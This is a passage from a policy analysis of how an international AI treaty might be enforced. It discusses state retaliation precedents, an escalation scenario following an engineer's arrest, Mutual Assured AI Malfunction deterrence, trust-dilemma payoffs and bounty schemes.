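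A state can also punish the individuals who enforce a rule. In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order allowing sanctions on people who help the International Criminal Court investigate Americans or nationals of allies such as Israel. The United States has since sanctioned 13 court officials, according to Human Rights First (2026): ten judges, two deputy prosecutors and the former chief prosecutor. Three of the judges are suing to overturn the sanctions, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

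On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. It cited the court's jurisdiction over crimes by US nationals abroad (Human Rights Watch (2026), *US Sanctions International Criminal Court*), and a state outside an AI treaty would raise the same objection. The sanctions cut the court off from dollars, financial services and technology companies, and American businesses have six months to end their ties with it (Quell (2026), *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*). Trump had already urged all the court's members to leave, and some states have recently done so (Anderson (2026), *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up*).

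The EU has not used its Blocking Statute to protect the court. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) asked the EU to do so immediately, warning that European banks, insurers and technology companies that serve the court risk secondary sanctions. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026) reports that on 9 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort, and that the Commission had set no date for using it. The grace period ends in early April 2027. IANS's *US sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) describes the period as a chance for a diplomatic settlement.

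The sanctions on individuals evidently did not make the court give way, since the United States would otherwise have had little reason to sanction the whole institution. It is too early to say whether the court can work without dollars and American software. An agency running an AI treaty would be at least as exposed to sanctions, because it would need banks, cloud services and access to chip factories. If the United States stayed outside the treaty, the agency would have to arrange these elsewhere before its first enforcement action.

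Visa bans are a milder form of retaliation. In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms. The ban came less than three weeks after the Commission had fined X €120 million under that law. The Commission did not back down, and in January 2026 it opened a new investigation of X over Grok. A visa ban would be a more serious problem for an inspector who had to visit American data centres than for a former commissioner.

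Exit bans keep a state's own people at home. In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand over their passports. A year later the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two founders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. Neither measure was a response to a foreign arrest, but an exit ban would prevent case 3 by stopping the engineer from going abroad. It would also take away her chance to defect. The harshest measure against individuals is detaining the other side's citizens, as China did after Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou.

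### Trade retaliation

China often matches a foreign measure closely. On 24 July 2026 it banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to 14 EU entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. The EU had just sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026). By matching the number of targets, a state signals that its response is limited. In November the EU removed one Chinese company from its sanctions list, and China's commerce ministry said it was reviewing requests from European companies to be removed from China's list. The ministry did not say that the two were connected, and the EU's wider sanctions on Russia remained.

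Retaliation did change enforcement in a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of the company's major decisions because it feared that the owner would move technology and production to China. Within days China stopped exports of the many Nexperia chips that are finished there. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers could not quickly replace them and soon ran short. On 19 November, after China had begun to let shipments through again, the Dutch government suspended its order. An AI coalition should therefore find out which of its own industries depend on the target state before it seizes anything.

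Trade measures can also last longer than the dispute that caused them. In March 2019, three months after Meng's arrest, China blocked canola from two large Canadian exporters, citing pests. It restored their access in May 2022, eight months after she went home.

### Military responses

None of the arrests, sanctions and seizures above led to an armed attack. States have used force mainly in response to force. After the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, but gave warning beforehand. Nobody died, and a ceasefire followed within a day. Iran showed much less restraint after an attack in February 2026 killed its supreme leader. It struck several Gulf states that hosted American forces, and in early March drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

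Neither response undid the original strikes. But the attacks on Amazon's buildings show that data centres are already targets in war, including in countries that did not start it. A treaty member that hosted the coalition's computing clusters would face the same danger even if another member carried out the strike.

### From an arrest or a seized shipment to a conflict

A limited act can look like the start of a larger one. In 1993 the United States believed a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found no such ingredients. China still remembers the affair as a humiliation. If a coalition stopped a ship it suspected of carrying AI chips, the target state might see the beginning of a blockade and send warships to escort the next ship. The *Yinhe* dispute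 ended peacefully partly because both governments accepted an inspection in a third country.

Domestic pressure makes it harder for a target government to back down. After Israel secretly bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria denied having had one and did not retaliate. An arrest at a busy airport can't stay secret for long, and the engineer's family, colleagues and national press would demand her return. Article XII of the MIRI draft would add to this pressure because it requires a party using force to make a public statement, so the target government would have to respond in front of its own public.

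A government that fears losing a race may act before it grows weaker. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off most of its imported oil. Japan's leaders expected the navy to run out of fuel and attacked while it could still fight. A chip embargo puts less immediate pressure on a government than an oil embargo because chips already in a data centre keep working for years. But a government that thought superintelligence was a year away might feel the same pressure. It could speed up its project, take more risks with safety or try to damage the coalition's data centres.

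Attacks on data centres are especially easy to misread because the same building may be used to train a model, store hospital records and run army software. A government that found intruders in its network could not easily tell whether they wanted to spoil one training run or prepare for war.

### One arrest, step by step

In this scenario, Country A has charged the engineer, and Country C arrests her as she changes planes. Her home state, Country B, is outside the treaty, supports her project and has strong cyber and missile forces.

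| What happens | How the coalition could stop | How Country B could stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Country C arrests her at Country A's request | Country A withdraws the request, or offers to drop the charge in return for information | It contests the case in Country C's courts |
| 2. Country B calls the arrest a kidnapping and forbids anyone to give Country A evidence | Country A publishes its evidence and says it seeks no other staff | It leaves the order unenforced |
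| 3. Country B detains two citizens of Country C and bans its researchers from travelling | Country C's minister refuses extradition | It frees the detainees through a third country |
| 4. The coalition cuts off chips, and Country B stops exporting rare earths | It sets a date on which the ban will end | It suspends its own ban for the same period |
| 5. Country B fears that she has revealed the project's plans, so it moves the work to a military site and speeds it up | It asks for an inspection before assuming the worst | It admits inspectors from a neutral country |
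| 6. The coalition secretly corrupts the training run, and Country B finds the intruders | It uses a hotline to say that it has not touched military systems | It repairs the damage and says nothing in public |
| 7. Country B shuts down a data centre in Country A, and patients die when a hospital loses its records | It answers only against the computers used in the attack | It offers a mutual ban on attacking data centres |
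| 8. Country A bombs the project's power station, and Country B fires on Country A's bases | It declares the operation over | It gives warning and hits an empty target |

The first four steps have precedents, and governments have usually stopped there. Steps 5 to 8 are conjecture, since no arrest of a researcher has yet led to an attack on a data centre. The dispute becomes much more dangerous at step 5, when the argument over the researcher gives way to worry about time. Country B is hurrying because of what she may have said, and the coalition can see that it is hurrying but doesn't know why.

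Retaliation is easier to stop when neither government has to admit defeat. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. China released the 24 crew members after eleven days, in return for a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death but did not accept blame. In the engineer's case, a judge's ruling that the conduct is not a crime in Country C could serve the same purpose. Country A could accept the ruling out of respect for the court, and Country B could claim success.

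### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage like that in step 6 can keep rival states from racing to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

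Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that tries to build a superintelligence before anyone else. Every other country is in danger if that state loses control of the system, and at its mercy if it keeps control, so its rivals have a reason to stop the project either way. They also have the means, because large data centres are hard to protect and their staff can be bribed or blackmailed. A state that understands this should expect its attempt to fail, and so should not try. This deterrent doesn't require a treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), as they call it, already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

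They set out an example of an escalation ladder:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Stealing a model or secretly spoiling its training.
3. Openly attacking data centres or power plants with malware, or deleting code.
4. Bombing data centres or their power plants.
5. Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They expect bombing to be unnecessary in most cases. A state could build underground to protect its project, but they estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

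The theory does not depend on who has joined a treaty, so it also applies to the coalition. If members kept their own superintelligence project, the engineer's government would have the same reason to sabotage it. The MIRI draft avoids this by banning such projects for its members too, but outsiders would have to believe that the members were complying.

### Red lines, hidden projects and early strikes

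A threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "destabilizing" projects, and the closest they come to a definite line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Companies automate research gradually, so rivals may disagree about when someone has crossed that line. David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft, argued in 2025 that such a line comes too late and that states need earlier ones.

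Hendrycks and colleagues foresee part of this problem. They want states to make the escalation ladder public, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the beginning of a war. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would separate dangerous projects from data centres that run consumer chatbots. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets. Inspections would help show what is happening at a site, but governments would still have to agree on what is forbidden. A treaty limit on training operations is a crude way to define that, but it is clear to everyone.

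Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. This is plausible for the enormous sites that leading companies use today, but developers may not always need such sites. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also think a large project would be hard to hide, but they accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many places or needed much less computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues place less centralised development in the "far future", where they hope AI inspectors can deal with it. It may arrive much sooner if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

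The most serious weakness of deterrence by sabotage is the incentive to strike early. Under mutual assured destruction, a country whose missiles can survive an attack can wait, because it can retaliate afterwards. But a threat of sabotage stops working once the rival has a superintelligence or has finished an underground site. If the country making the threat is unsure how much time remains, attacking too soon is safer for it than attacking too late.

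Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a project could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes". Katzke and Futerman write that a government might do so if it judged that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war, while a rival's superintelligence would threaten its security permanently. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were falling behind regularly went to war.

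*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states make sabotage less violent by developing better cyberattacks, so that they do not need missiles, and by building large data centres far from cities. Training runs often go wrong unpredictably, so an attacker could disguise sabotage as an ordinary fault and cause little diplomatic trouble. But a government that expects disguised sabotage may mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate against a rival. Secret attacks are also hard to reconcile with the demand that everyone know each side's readiness to use them.

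### Deter, persuade or target a few people?

MIRI's researchers think that credible enforcement would deter outsiders, so members would rarely have to carry out their threats. This argument is most convincing in cases 1 and 2, where a member controls the territory, the chips or the company. JD.com accepted ten years of supervision because the EU could refuse it something it wanted. The argument is less convincing in case 4 if the engineer's government can retaliate against members, as happened to the Netherlands over Nexperia. For deterrence to work, that government must also believe that stopping the project will make it safer. If it expects an attack even after it stops, or thinks its rivals are secretly continuing, the threat gives it a reason to speed up the project.

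Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty to need little enforcement. They argue that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would contradict their definition.)

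Let *p* be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is more than one ninth, or about 11 percent. This low threshold is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect monitoring would be enough and the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough".

The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, a state will hold back only if it sees at least a 50 percent chance that its rival will too. If it is worth more than 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the state will race however much it trusts its rival. A government that expects to control its superintelligence and dominate its rivals may well see the payoffs this way. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent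 risk of losing control but builds the system anyway because it sees a 20 percent risk that China will otherwise build it.

Their argument works best for governments that already fear superintelligence. In case 4, such a government would close the engineer's project itself, but would still need its own police and inspectors to deal with private companies. However, it would also have much less reason to stay outside the treaty. The holdouts would mostly be governments that see less danger or more to gain, and the coalition would have to persuade them before it could rely on their self-interest.

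Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* proposes that people who break AI safety rules pay enormous fines to whoever reports them, and that developers insure themselves against those fines. A great power such as the United States could apply the rules to foreigners who do business with its citizens, wherever the offence took place, without waiting for other countries to agree. Extinction Bounties considers armed conflict very unlikely because the plan would affect only a few thousand leading researchers, many of whom are worried about AI.

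The arrests of Meng in Vancouver and of Abedini and Xu in Milan did not lead to fighting, so the evidence so far supports the narrow claim about war. But the small number of researchers is not entirely reassuring. If only a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI, as Scher and colleagues report many in the field believe, then arresting ten could seriously damage a country's programme. Its government would respond to that damage rather than to the number of people arrested. The arrest of Meng alone disrupted relations between China and Canada for almost three years.

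Bounties would also make a crisis harder to control. In the scenario above, governments can stop escalating because they choose when to arrest people, what to publish and when to drop charges. An informant who wants the reward has no reason to wait for a summit to finish or for talks about detainees to succeed. A country that adopted the scheme could reduce this risk by letting informants report in secret and requiring a senior official's approval before anyone acted against a foreigner.
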